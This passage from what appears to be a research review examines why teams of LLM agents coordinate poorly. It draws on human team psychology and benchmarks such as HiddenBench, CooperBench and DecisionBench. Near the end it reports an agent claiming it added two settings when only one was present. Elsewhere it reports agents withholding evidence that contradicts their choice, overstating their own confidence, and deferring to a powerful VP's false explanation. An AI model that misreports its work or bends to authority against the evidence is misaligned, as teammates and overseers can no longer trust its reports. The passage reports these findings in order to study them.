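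The *PerspectiveGap Leaderboard* covers the original 27 models and ranks GPT-5.5 first, at 62.0 percent. Sun and colleagues later extended the test to 33 models. GPT-5.5 still ranked first, and the average pass rate was 17.2 percent.

| Model | Passed when listing | Passed when writing | Required pieces included when listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 95.4% |
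| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 95.3% |

The pass rates understate how well most of these models did, because a single mistake fails the whole scenario. Claude Opus 4.8 included 95 percent of the required pieces, and 94 percent of the pieces it handed out went to the right role. Across all 33 models, the lists contained an average of 2.2 misplaced pieces per scenario.

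One of the more serious mistakes is leaving a reviewer without the shared background, because the reviewer then cannot tell whether the work answers the question. In the original 27-model results, models made this mistake for 17 to 45 percent of the reviewer roles that needed the background, depending on the type of scenario. Sun and colleagues also describe models that would give a coder the private tests meant for checking the coder's work, and others that put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where the worker would find it too late.

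The test didn't run the workers, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes would spoil a job. Extra information may also be useful. For example, a description of the reviewer's duties counts as a leak if sent to the theorist, but it could help the theorist know who handles what.

Comparing the two versions of the task shows whether models know what a role needs but fail to act on it. This seems true of GPT-5.4, which passed a quarter of the scenarios when listing and almost none when writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, passing 5.9 percent when listing and 25.5 percent when writing. Most models failed most scenarios even when listing, so their trouble began with judging what a teammate needs.

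### Titles, names and claims of confidence

To follow the best-informed teammate, agents need a basis for their directory of who knows what. The easiest one to use is a label, such as a job title. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested how far agents trust such labels. One agent reported that an outside supplier had caused a service failure, and a second agent, the reviewer, could check the logs, which showed an internal cause. The reviewer endorsed the false explanation in 20 percent of runs when it came from a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and evaluation, and in 1.7 percent when it came from an intern.

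A smaller experiment of 48 runs tested title and power separately. Power raised errors by 25 percentage points, just short of statistical significance, while calling the reporter a vice-president instead of an engineer lowered them by 8 points. So the title alone probably did little. This experiment concerned rank, and a label of expertise such as "security expert" might have more influence, whether or not it is deserved.

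A model's name is a better label, because models do differ. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of eleven models pass parts of its work to the others. When the models were given only names, they chose the best peer for the required skill 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for random choice. Some also favoured models from their own maker. GPT-5.5 chose them 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though on only 52 occasions.

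Agents can also ask each other how confident they are. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a command-line task before they started, and all of them were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Because the size of the error varies by model, a directory can't correct for it by lowering every estimate by the same amount. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by an average of 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. If both claimed a 70 percent chance, their real chances would be about 57 and 32 percent, judging by these averages.

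A model's confidence still gives some indication of whether it will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the models they tested were overconfident, but that most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task, which is when a teammate might ask how confident they are. Some models, but not all, judged their abilities more realistically after failing.

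A model's description of itself may also reflect little self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how well they would do under different conditions and compared the answers with their measured results. For ability in different subjects, the correlation was only 0.06, while the average results of other models predicted a model's scores with a correlation of 0.83. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so these figures are of little help in judging which of two agents is better at a given subject. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a test more relevant to a directory, in which they showed each model its own past results across a range of behaviours. The model's predictions about itself improved, but a different model given the same record predicted them better.

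*MetaCogAgent* (2026) proposes weighing an agent's stated confidence against its past success on similar tasks. A large difference between the two may mean that the task is unlike those in the agent's record.

### Whether a correct directory is enough

Gao and colleagues tested records directly, by giving models different information about their peers.

| What a model could learn about its peers | Share of handoffs that went to the best peer |
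| --- | --- |
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Makers' claims and public leaderboards | 7.5% |
| Written assessments by two other models | 15.5% |
| Success rates on earlier tasks, in its instructions | 20.8% |
| The same success rates, available on request | 29.5% |

Models chose peers best when they had records of past results, and better still when they could look up those records at the moment of need. But the experiment defined the "best peer" as the one with the highest success rate in those same records, so a model that always followed them would have scored close to 100 percent. Even in the best condition, about seven handoffs in ten went to other peers. Some of these choices may have been sensible, since a program inferred which skill each handoff required and the model may have judged differently. Better choices did not improve the final work, because the models handed off at most 0.41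 times per task on average, too rarely for the choice of peer to matter much.

Ma and colleagues found something similar when an orchestrator had to choose one of three agents to review a contract. Only the legal reviewer could read the company policies that revealed the contract's most serious defect. The agents described their own abilities, and in 62.1 percent of 240 runs the orchestrator chose an agent other than the legal reviewer, usually a generalist. The legal reviewer caught the defect in 84 percent of its reviews and the generalist in 35 percent.

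Under the standard conditions, the orchestrator passed over the legal reviewer in 23 of 30 runs, and false claims of ability were not the main cause. The generalist judged its own ability accurately on average, and a third agent, the commercial reviewer, exaggerated most. A registry of each agent's verified abilities reduced that rate by 23 percentage points. Removing the orchestrator's deadline reduced it by 57 points, although the reviewers' abilities stayed the same. The legal reviewer had asked for several days and the contract was due in twelve hours, so the orchestrator may have known who the expert was but put speed first.

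Agent teams therefore have trouble both recognising the expert and using what the expert knows, and the second problem remains even when the directory of who knows what is correct. Where agents don't know who is best informed, as on the maths questions, the harness can log what each has read and how well it has done on similar work. Where they know and still compromise or choose a faster teammate, more information about expertise will help little. The harness would then have to use the directory on the team's behalf, by sending the question to the recorded expert or giving the expert's answer more weight than the others' votes. Errors in the directory would then do more harm, because the other agents' answers would do less to offset a bad one from the supposed expert.

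## Unshared information: why agents do not ask for what others know

A harness can send a question to the right expert only if some agent asks it. Often no agent does, because each holds one piece of the answer and nothing in its context shows that a teammate holds another. Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, which are group decisions where the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling the facts they hold privately.

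### Three ways out of a village

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested agent teams on HiddenBench, their collection of 65 hidden profiles, which they first posted in May 2025. In one of them, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate after heavy rain. All four know that they can reach West City over a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or on foot. They also all know that West City's hotels are ready with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, the school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Going by these seven facts, North Hill is the worst choice.

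Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't.

| Agent | Private fact | What it suggests by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge is still usable |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water | The river will rise, perhaps harmlessly |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | The tunnel is probably open |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | There is a fire somewhere on the truck's route |

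Agents 1 and 2 together know that the bridge is about to flood, and agents 3 and 4 together know that a fire has cut off the tunnel. The only remaining route is the driveway to North Hill. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the team has distributed knowledge of the right answer before anyone speaks.

None of the four facts seems worth mentioning by itself. If anything, a river that is still below the bridge is a reason to use the bridge. Agent 1 would see why its fact matters only after hearing about the dam, and agent 2 only after hearing about the river. So an agent has to volunteer a fact that looks unimportant, or ask a question without knowing whether anyone can answer it.

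### Why people repeat what everyone knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Each member had a different two, so the group together still had all eight.

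Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. In one version of the experiment, discussion strengthened the mistake, with 61 percent of the members preferring B beforehand and 75 percent afterwards. This happened although the experimenters had told all participants that their teammates might have information they lacked.

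In Stasser and Titus's explanation, unshared facts can go unmentioned even when nobody hides them, because a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one member knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and in a hidden profile most of those facts are shared. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that people fail to correct for repetition, so an argument can gain weight just because several members bring it up.

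Later studies also found that groups favour shared facts in discussion and that this affects their decisions. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises their result: groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that groups of three spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision.

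Reducing the repetition of shared facts is not enough to bring out private ones. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups repeated shared facts about half as often when a language model assisted each member individually. But they mentioned hardly more private facts about the best candidate (an average of 1.9, against 1.7 without the model). When a model assisted the group as a whole, the average was 2.3.

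Groups whose members know each other seem to handle divided information better. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups evidence about a crime. Groups of strangers were most likely to identify the right suspect when everyone had all the clues. Groups that included acquaintances were most likely to do so when critical clues were divided among members, because they pooled their information while the strangers only combined their opinions.

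Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) tested one possible reason, that members do not know which colleague to ask, by telling groups which member knew more about which subject. Groups brought up more of their unshared information when everyone knew who the experts were. This connects hidden profiles with transactive memory, in which members rely on a directory of who knows what. Ben, who printed too many conference tickets, had no entry in such a directory to use. An entry gives members a reason to ask a particular colleague, and it lets that colleague know that nobody else will supply the fact.

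### Agent teams on HiddenBench

In HiddenBench, each agent receives the shared facts and its private fact in a single randomly ordered list. The harness does not indicate which fact is private or that the other agents' lists differ. The agents speak in turn for several rounds, and then each votes. The main score is the share of agents that vote for the correct option.

Teams running on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta had an average success rate of 30.1 percent, while single agents with all the information averaged 80.7 percent on the same work. This difference of 50.6 points is called the coordination gap. Random voting among three options would have scored 33 percent.

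Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four. Each group chatted for 15 minutes, and each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another dollar if the whole group got it right.

| Correct votes on three tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

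Discussion gave people slightly more than half of the improvement they would have gotten from having all the facts, and gave the agents slightly less than a third. The comparison is rough, since it rests on three tasks and one model, but both people and agents improve by talking and still do much worse than they would if they shared everything they know.

A model's score with all the facts was a poor predictor of how well a team of its copies would do. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.1 percent after discussion and 98.1 percent with all the facts, and this 31-point gap was the smallest among the 15 models. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, at 75 points. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion.

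Discussion helped larger teams less. With GPT-4.1, it added 35 points in teams of three, 25 in teams of four and less than one in teams of seven. Lu, Yuan and McLeod likewise found that larger human groups spend more of their discussion on shared information. But Li and colleagues wrote new tasks for the larger agent teams, only five for each size. A larger team also has more private facts to bring out, which alone may explain the decline. If each agent had an 80 percent chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts would come out in 51 percent of discussions among three agents and 21 percent among seven.

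### Bringing facts out and putting them together

A team can fail because its agents never share the facts or because they can't combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues ran 18 of the tasks under different arrangements. In one, the harness added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent wrote a summary each round of what the others had disclosed.

They also tested a short protocol that did not tell the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainties, then votes.

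| Correct votes on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| With the protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All facts in the first messages | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The bottom row shows that these agents could combine the facts once they had them. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) reached the same conclusion using a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. Workers copied out the cards they saw, and a program checked the copies and put them in one table for the agent that answered. Accuracy was 26 percent when three workers saw two cards each and 100 percent when four workers covered all 16. With all the cards in the table, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 58 points higher than a model with 70 billion that reasoned without the table. Han notes that a stronger model can make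 better use of the evidence it receives, but cannot work out a clue it hasn't received.

The protocol's improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests. On all 65 tasks, the same two models scored about 34 and 55 percent in ordinary discussion, far above their scores on these 18. Either the sample was unusually hard or something about these runs was different. The protocol also suits the benchmark, because the private facts in these tasks are mostly evidence against the leading option, which is what the protocol has agents look for. Asking for objections may bring out less when private facts support the leading option or concern something else.

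### Were the agents simply not told?

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to recognise, or to act on, the possibility that others know something they haven't said. They contrast agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which said things like "Your point about the dam is new to me" and asked for missing facts, with weaker models, which quickly agreed on East Town. The run with all the facts in the first messages supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the facts usually stayed hidden, but an agent can leave out a fact for reasons unrelated to what it believes about its teammates.

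One reason is that nobody had told the agents that their information differed. An agent that assumes everyone has the same facts has no reason to share them. Li and colleagues tested this on three tasks with GPT-4.1, which scored 23.3 percent under the standard instructions, 36.7 percent when the agents were told that their information differed, and 46.7 percent when they were told to share everything. The model scored 73.3 percent with all the facts, so the warning closed about a quarter of the gap and the instruction to share closed almost half. The missing warning is therefore only part of the explanation, and Stasser and Titus's students also failed after a warning.

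HiddenBench's standard prompt may have weakened the instruction to share by telling agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which leaves little room for eight facts. An agent that has to select will probably share the facts most obviously relevant to the decision, which in a hidden profile are the misleading ones. A run with longer messages would show how much of the failure comes from this limit.

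### Agreeing too early

Agents may also give up a correct minority view before the evidence for it comes out. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this with a simple model in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. Each agent has a private answer and a public one. When the visible majority disagrees with an agent's private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate, and then adopts it as its own with probability *a*. If the agent instead states its own answer, it may reconsider because others disagree, and *γ* is the net rate at which this reconsideration moves agents towards the correct answer.

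Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, this minority shrinks by a fraction *ca*, as its members go over to the majority, and grows by a fraction (1 − *c*)*γ*, as open disagreement makes others reconsider. It therefore grows only if *c* is below a critical value:

*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

For example, *c\** is about 0.55 when *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5. The team can then recover from a wrong majority if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time.

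Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent in every round for an answer that no other agent would see. They do not claim that this answer is what the model really believes. The further the withholding rate lay above its critical value, the less a team gained from discussion. This held on their own hidden profiles, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on a fourth test. When told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, agents withheld less and teams gained more from discussion.

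In another experiment with four models, the researchers controlled how often agents withheld their private answers. When agents always went along with the majority, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they always stated their private answer, only GPT-4o mini gained more than before. The other three models already gave the same answer in public as in private, so politeness was not limiting their gains.

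The agents in this experiment knew which notes only they had, and each message had a line for disclosing one of them. Most had three private notes and three rounds, so they could have disclosed everything. Models that reason before answering still tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold notes that pointed to the correct one. Stasser and Titus described the same preference for supporting evidence in people. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question but was worse at using it.

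Early agreement therefore explains some failures, but the facts that agents share also matter. The mathematical model tracks only answers, and it underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority. Mansuri and colleagues found that the additional recoveries happened when hidden clues became part of the shared evidence.

Li and colleagues also had mixed results when they tried to prevent early agreement. Instructing one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others raised the score from 23.3 to 49.2 percent. The same change lowered the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9 to 30.6 percent, presumably because its agents were already exchanging facts and the opposing agent disrupted the exchange.

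### Tasks that one model wrote and selected

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks in HiddenBench. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents' accuracy before any discussion was at least 80 percent with all the facts and at most 20 percent with one private fact each. This ensures that the tasks are hidden profiles, but also that GPT-4.1 does well with all the facts, which is the baseline for measuring its teams.

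The selection can't explain the main result, because Li and colleagues did not choose tasks on which discussion failed. The other models also did badly before discussion, scoring from 8 to 22 percent, and most did well with all the facts. The selection does limit what we can conclude from the size of the gap, since the tasks contain shared facts that GPT-4.1 wrote to mislead, and few real jobs are set up that way.

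In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) avoided this by building tasks from 12 collections of real material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each question, they looked for a minimal set of facts that would answer it and gave each participant one fact. A coordinator chose which participants to question in each round and made the final decision. Across eight models, success was 22.9 points lower than when one model had all the facts. It fell by another 19.9 points when participants had to find their fact, such as one worker's payment of $5,012 in a tax case, in a source document.

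So a coordination gap also appears when the task has no planted misleading option, though here it was less than half as large as in HiddenBench. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the models and the form of discussion also differed.

### Newer models, and instructions to think about teammates

In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran all 65 HiddenBench tasks with two newer models and eight rounds of discussion. They also tested Li and colleagues' diagnosis fairly directly by instructing agents to consider what each of the others might know, lack or believe before speaking or voting.

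| HiddenBench score | Ordinary instructions | Told to consider what others know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.5 | 79.2 |

Even without the added instruction, both models did at least as well as the best of the original 15. A single agent can score at most 100, so the coordination gap is at most 33 points for Qwen and 29 for DeepSeek. The failure has therefore become much less common on this benchmark, and the 30.1 percent average applies to an older generation of models.

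The added instruction helped each model by about eight points, which fits the diagnosis. But it also told agents to ask targeted questions and share evidence that others might lack. Telling agents only to ask and share, without mentioning what others know, might have worked equally well, and Li and colleagues' own protocol is close to such an instruction.

### Telling agents who knows what

The experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum suggests a different remedy, telling each agent what kind of information the others have. In the evacuation task, this might mean telling everyone that agent 2 is in touch with the dam's operators, without revealing what they said. No published experiment with agents seems to have tested this remedy by itself. Pappu and colleagues gave agents the student president task, but they tested whether teammates follow one fully informed expert, not whether they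 pool what each knows.

The nearest test is another experiment by Ruan and colleagues, in which one agent answers questions by querying others that can each search only one website. The researchers gave the first agent additional instructions explaining this limit and noting that the website descriptions indicate what each agent is likely to know. On 53 questions, the score for matching the correct answer rose from 29.6 to 34.9 with Qwen3.8-27B and from 41.6 to 45.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The instructions also included advice on wording queries and interpreting replies, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the information about what each agent was likely to know.

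Knowing whom to ask helps little if the question is too narrow. In some of Park and colleagues' finance tasks, one participant held all but one of the key facts. In those tasks, letting everyone speak in turn outperformed a coordinator that chose and questioned the speakers by a particularly large margin. Broadening the coordinator's questions, or removing them, reduced the difference. A coordinator that asks narrow questions learns about what it already suspects, which usually doesn't include the decisive fact in a hidden profile because nobody suspects it.

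Agents can learn to ask more broadly. Park and colleagues trained a coordinator and its participants together, with a reward that depended only on the final decision, and the agents developed a short routine for collecting everyone's information. A coordinator that asks everyone for everything hardly needs a directory of who knows what. This is practical in a small team, but with dozens of agents and long documents, the replies would fill the coordinator's context, and it would again have to know whom to ask.

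## Shared mental models: wrong expectations about what a teammate is doing

An agent can use a directory to find out whom to ask, but not to predict what that teammate will do next. Two coding agents may agree on which of them knows the database and still rewrite the same function, because each expects the other to leave it alone. Psychologists attribute smooth coordination in human teams to shared mental models, which are similar beliefs among members about the task, the team and what each member will do next.

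### Similar beliefs instead of divided knowledge

A mental model is the knowledge that someone uses to explain how a system works and predict what it will do. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked with military teams, applied the idea to groups in 1990. They had noticed that expert teams often coordinate without talking. They proposed that the members understand the situation in the same way, so each can predict what the others will do and need. Lim and Klein (2006) point out that shared understanding should help most when time is short and the team has little chance to talk.

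Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) proposed that team members hold models of their equipment, their task, their teammates and the way they work together. The table applies this list to two coding agents.

| Subject | What both agents should expect | Example of a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | How the merge tool treats two changes to the same lines | One agent thinks the tool will keep both changes, the other that it will report a conflict |
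| Task | What the finished program must do | One thinks an empty search should return everything, the other that it should return nothing |
| Teammates | What each agent is good at and tends to do | One assumes its partner always writes tests, but the partner writes them only on request |
| Interaction | Who does what, and in which order | Each waits for the other to change a shared function first |

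Later researchers usually combine these into two, a model of the task and a model of the team.

Transactive memory requires members to know different things and agree on who knows what, whereas a shared mental model requires them to believe the same things. When Ana, Ben and Chloe organise their conference, Ana doesn't need to know the caterer's deadline as long as she knows that Chloe does. But if Ana expects lunch to start when the main speaker finishes and Chloe has ordered it for noon, Ana has no reason to ask about the time, even though she knows Chloe is the person to ask.

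The concepts overlap in one place, because a directory that everyone agrees on is a shared belief about the team. Researchers have seldom studied them together. Only four of the 65 studies in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's meta-analysis measured both.

### How researchers measure similarity

*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) describes the usual methods. Researchers analyse the task and choose its main concepts. Each team member then separately rates how closely each pair of concepts is related, which takes 45 ratings for ten concepts. A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network of the most closely related concepts, and an index called C measures how much two people's networks overlap.

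This method compares how people connect what they know. Two pilots may both know how much fuel is left, but one connects low fuel with turning back and the other with finishing the mission quickly. Their answers would match on a questionnaire that asked only about the fuel. Many studies still use rating scales, on which members say how strongly they agree with statements about the task, because these are much quicker to fill in.

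The results depend on the method. In studies that used Pathfinder, similarity correlated at 0.31 with both teamwork behaviour (planning, coordinating, helping) and performance. In studies that used questionnaires, it correlated at −0.05 with teamwork behaviour and 0.39 with performance. Each figure comes from only three to six studies, and the questionnaire results for teamwork behaviour varied widely.

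### The evidence from human teams

*The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance* (Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues, 2000) reports the best-known experiment, in which 56 pairs of students flew missions in a computer flight-combat simulation. Each student rated pairs of concepts about the task and about the team, and a network program compared the partners' ratings. Pairs with more similar mental models, of either the task or the team, worked together better and performed better. Similarity helped performance only by improving teamwork, so among pairs that worked together equally well, it made no further difference.

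The questionnaire studies don't fit this explanation well, because they found that similar mental models were associated with good performance but not with better teamwork. The questionnaires may partly measure how much the members know, and that knowledge would help a team however it coordinates.

The larger meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus gives these averages, corrected for unreliable measurement:

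| What researchers measured | Correlation with teamwork behaviour | Correlation with performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of members' models | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of members' models | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Transactive memory and other divided knowledge | 0.62 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in performance between teams. Shared models seem to matter less than transactive memory, but the comparison is not quite fair because questionnaires on transactive memory often include questions about how smoothly the team coordinates, which is close to measuring teamwork behaviour itself. Specialisation alone had a correlation of 0.35 with performance, hardly more than similarity did.

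DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also tested the idea that shared models matter most when there is little time to talk. They expected the strongest correlations in action teams, such as surgical and combat teams. The correlation with teamwork behaviour was higher in action teams (0.33) than in decision-making teams (0.15). But the correlation with performance was lowest in action teams (0.25), compared with 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams. A group of agents writing a program is most like a project team, so the concept should apply to it, although perhaps not for the reason Cannon-Bowers and Salas had in mind.

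### Agreeing on a false picture

Cannon-Bowers and Salas defined shared mental models as knowledge that lets team members form accurate expectations. An index of similarity measures only whether members agree, and they can agree on a wrong model. To measure accuracy, researchers compare each member's model with a correct one, usually an expert's. If two members' models are both accurate, they must also be similar.

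Suppose agents A and B are adding features to an online bookshop. A is coding a £5 discount, and B is coding the receipt. Both have read the project's instruction file, which describes the stored prices as pounds including tax. Last month, a programmer changed the database to store prices in pence without tax and forgot to update the file. A third agent, C, has looked at the database.

| Question | A | B | C | Correct answer |
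| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What unit are the prices in? | Pounds | Pounds | Pence | Pence |
| Do they include tax? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who is writing the discount? | A | A | A | A |
| Who is writing the receipt? | B | B | B | B |

A and B agree on all four questions but are right about only two. A and C agree on only two, but they average three right answers out of four. If a researcher measured only similarity, A and B would look like the better team.

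The two agents' code fits together because both wrongly assumed that prices were in pounds rather than pence. The merge succeeds, but the customer gets five pence off, and the receipt for a £20 book shows £2,000. Talking to each other would not have helped, since each would have confirmed the other's belief. If they had also written the tests, they would probably have assumed pounds there too, and the tests would have passed.

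In human teams, the similarity and accuracy of members' mental models correlate about equally with performance, so researchers lose little by measuring whichever is easier. This may not hold for agents. A harness can make agents agree by giving them all the same file, and copies of one model share its blind spots, so agreement among agents is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among people.

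### Two agents, one program

*CooperBench* is the most detailed study so far of agents with different expectations. In it, two agents exchange messages while each adds a feature to its own copy of a program, and the researchers test the merged result.

The benchmark has 652 such tasks, based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, with reference solutions that change an average of 52 lines in one or two files. Eight of the researchers created the features and wrote a joint solution for each group, so they know the features are compatible. But in 77 percent of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged without adjustment. The agents therefore have to coordinate to avoid making conflicting changes.

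For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent. They also ran pairs that could not send messages.

| Tasks completed | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
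| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The two leading models succeeded about 25 percent of the time in pairs (Khatua and colleagues) and nearly half the time alone, a coordination gap of 20 to 21 points. MiniMax-M2 had the largest gap, at 22 points, and lost more than 60 percent of its solo success rate in pairs. These models are now a generation or more old, and the gap narrowed or reversed in later runs of the benchmark.

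Khatua and colleagues contrast these results with human teams, which they say usually become more productive with more members, but they did not study human programmers. Two people might also do worse than one person doing the whole job if they could not see each other's code or test the combined program before submitting it.

A smaller experiment tested larger teams on 46 tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. These tasks were unusually easy for pairs, since the best pairs succeeded on only about a quarter of the full benchmark. If each added agent also brings another feature that has to work, some decline is inevitable. Assuming features fail independently, a success rate of 68.6 percent for two means that each works about 83 percent of the time, so three would all work 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent.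 The actual scores were 10 and 17 points lower. This fits the idea that coordination gets harder as a team grows, but a single agent building all the features would have been a better comparison.

### Messages that prevented conflicts but not failures

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, divided about equally among plans, questions and progress reports. For four of the five models, messages significantly reduced the number of merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same part of a file and the merge tool cannot combine the two versions. But as the table shows, pairs that exchanged messages completed no more tasks than pairs that did not.

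Part of the reason is how the researchers merged the code. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs completed 20.4 percent of the tasks with messages and 13.9 percent without, and Claude pairs also did better with messages. When the ordinary merge failed, the researchers tried keeping both sides of each conflict, then had a small language model resolve any conflicts that remained. After these repairs, the advantage disappeared. The messages had mainly prevented conflicts that software could fix anyway, so they would have helped more in a project without such repairs.

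Conflicts occurred in 29.4 percent of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often (an average of 32.6 times per run, against 22.5) and asked fewer questions for each plan they sent. Khatua and colleagues regard questions as a symptom of coordination problems rather than a cure. This is plausible, since an agent with a clear plan from its partner has less to ask.

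### Agreeing where to edit, not what to build

Code changes can merge cleanly and still produce a program that doesn't work. Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination, which is agreement on who edits which lines, from semantic coordination, which is agreement on what the code should do. Their example is a task in Jinja2, a library for generating web pages, and involves a function that can group a list of users by city. One agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function.

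The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed on where the changes would go (lines 1161 to 1230), who would go first, and where the second option would be inserted. The first agent mentioned that its option should be off by default, like the equivalent option in Jinja2's sorting function. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy and reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues suggest that one message stating the exact default and asking the partner to copy it would have prevented the failure.

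These agents had what Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse would call a shared model of their interaction, but they had no shared model of their task. This fits the theory's claim that a team needs both, and it explains how a pair can communicate at length, seem well organised and still fail.

But the agents' instructions probably contributed. The prompt instructed them to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and divide each file into non-overlapping ranges. It included no instruction to agree on names, default values or behaviour. Khatua and colleagues had developed the prompt by adding instructions to prevent the failures, many of them overlapping edits, that they saw with earlier versions. The agents may therefore have talked about lines because of these instructions. Khatua and colleagues conclude that better prompts bring only small improvements, but they report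 no run in which the prompt instructed agents to agree on what to build.

### Three causes of failure

The researchers assigned each of the 50 failed runs that they read by hand to one of three causes.

Wrong expectations, in which an agent ignores work its partner has clearly announced, account for the 42 percent mentioned earlier. In a run that seems to fit this category, one agent added filter-registration functions to a file. Its partner rewrote a class in the same file and predicted that the merge would combine their changes cleanly. The merge produced no conflicts, but the new functions were gone, and the program crashed when it tried to load them.

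Another 32 percent were broken commitments. For example, one agent promised to add its own setting and its partner's to a part of the program. It later reported that it had added both, but only one was there after the merge, so the tests failed.

The remaining 26 percent were failures of communication. In one of these, an agent described a conflict and asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" The partner never answered, and both carried on with their own assumptions. (How people use replies and acknowledgements to prevent this belongs to the theory of common ground.)

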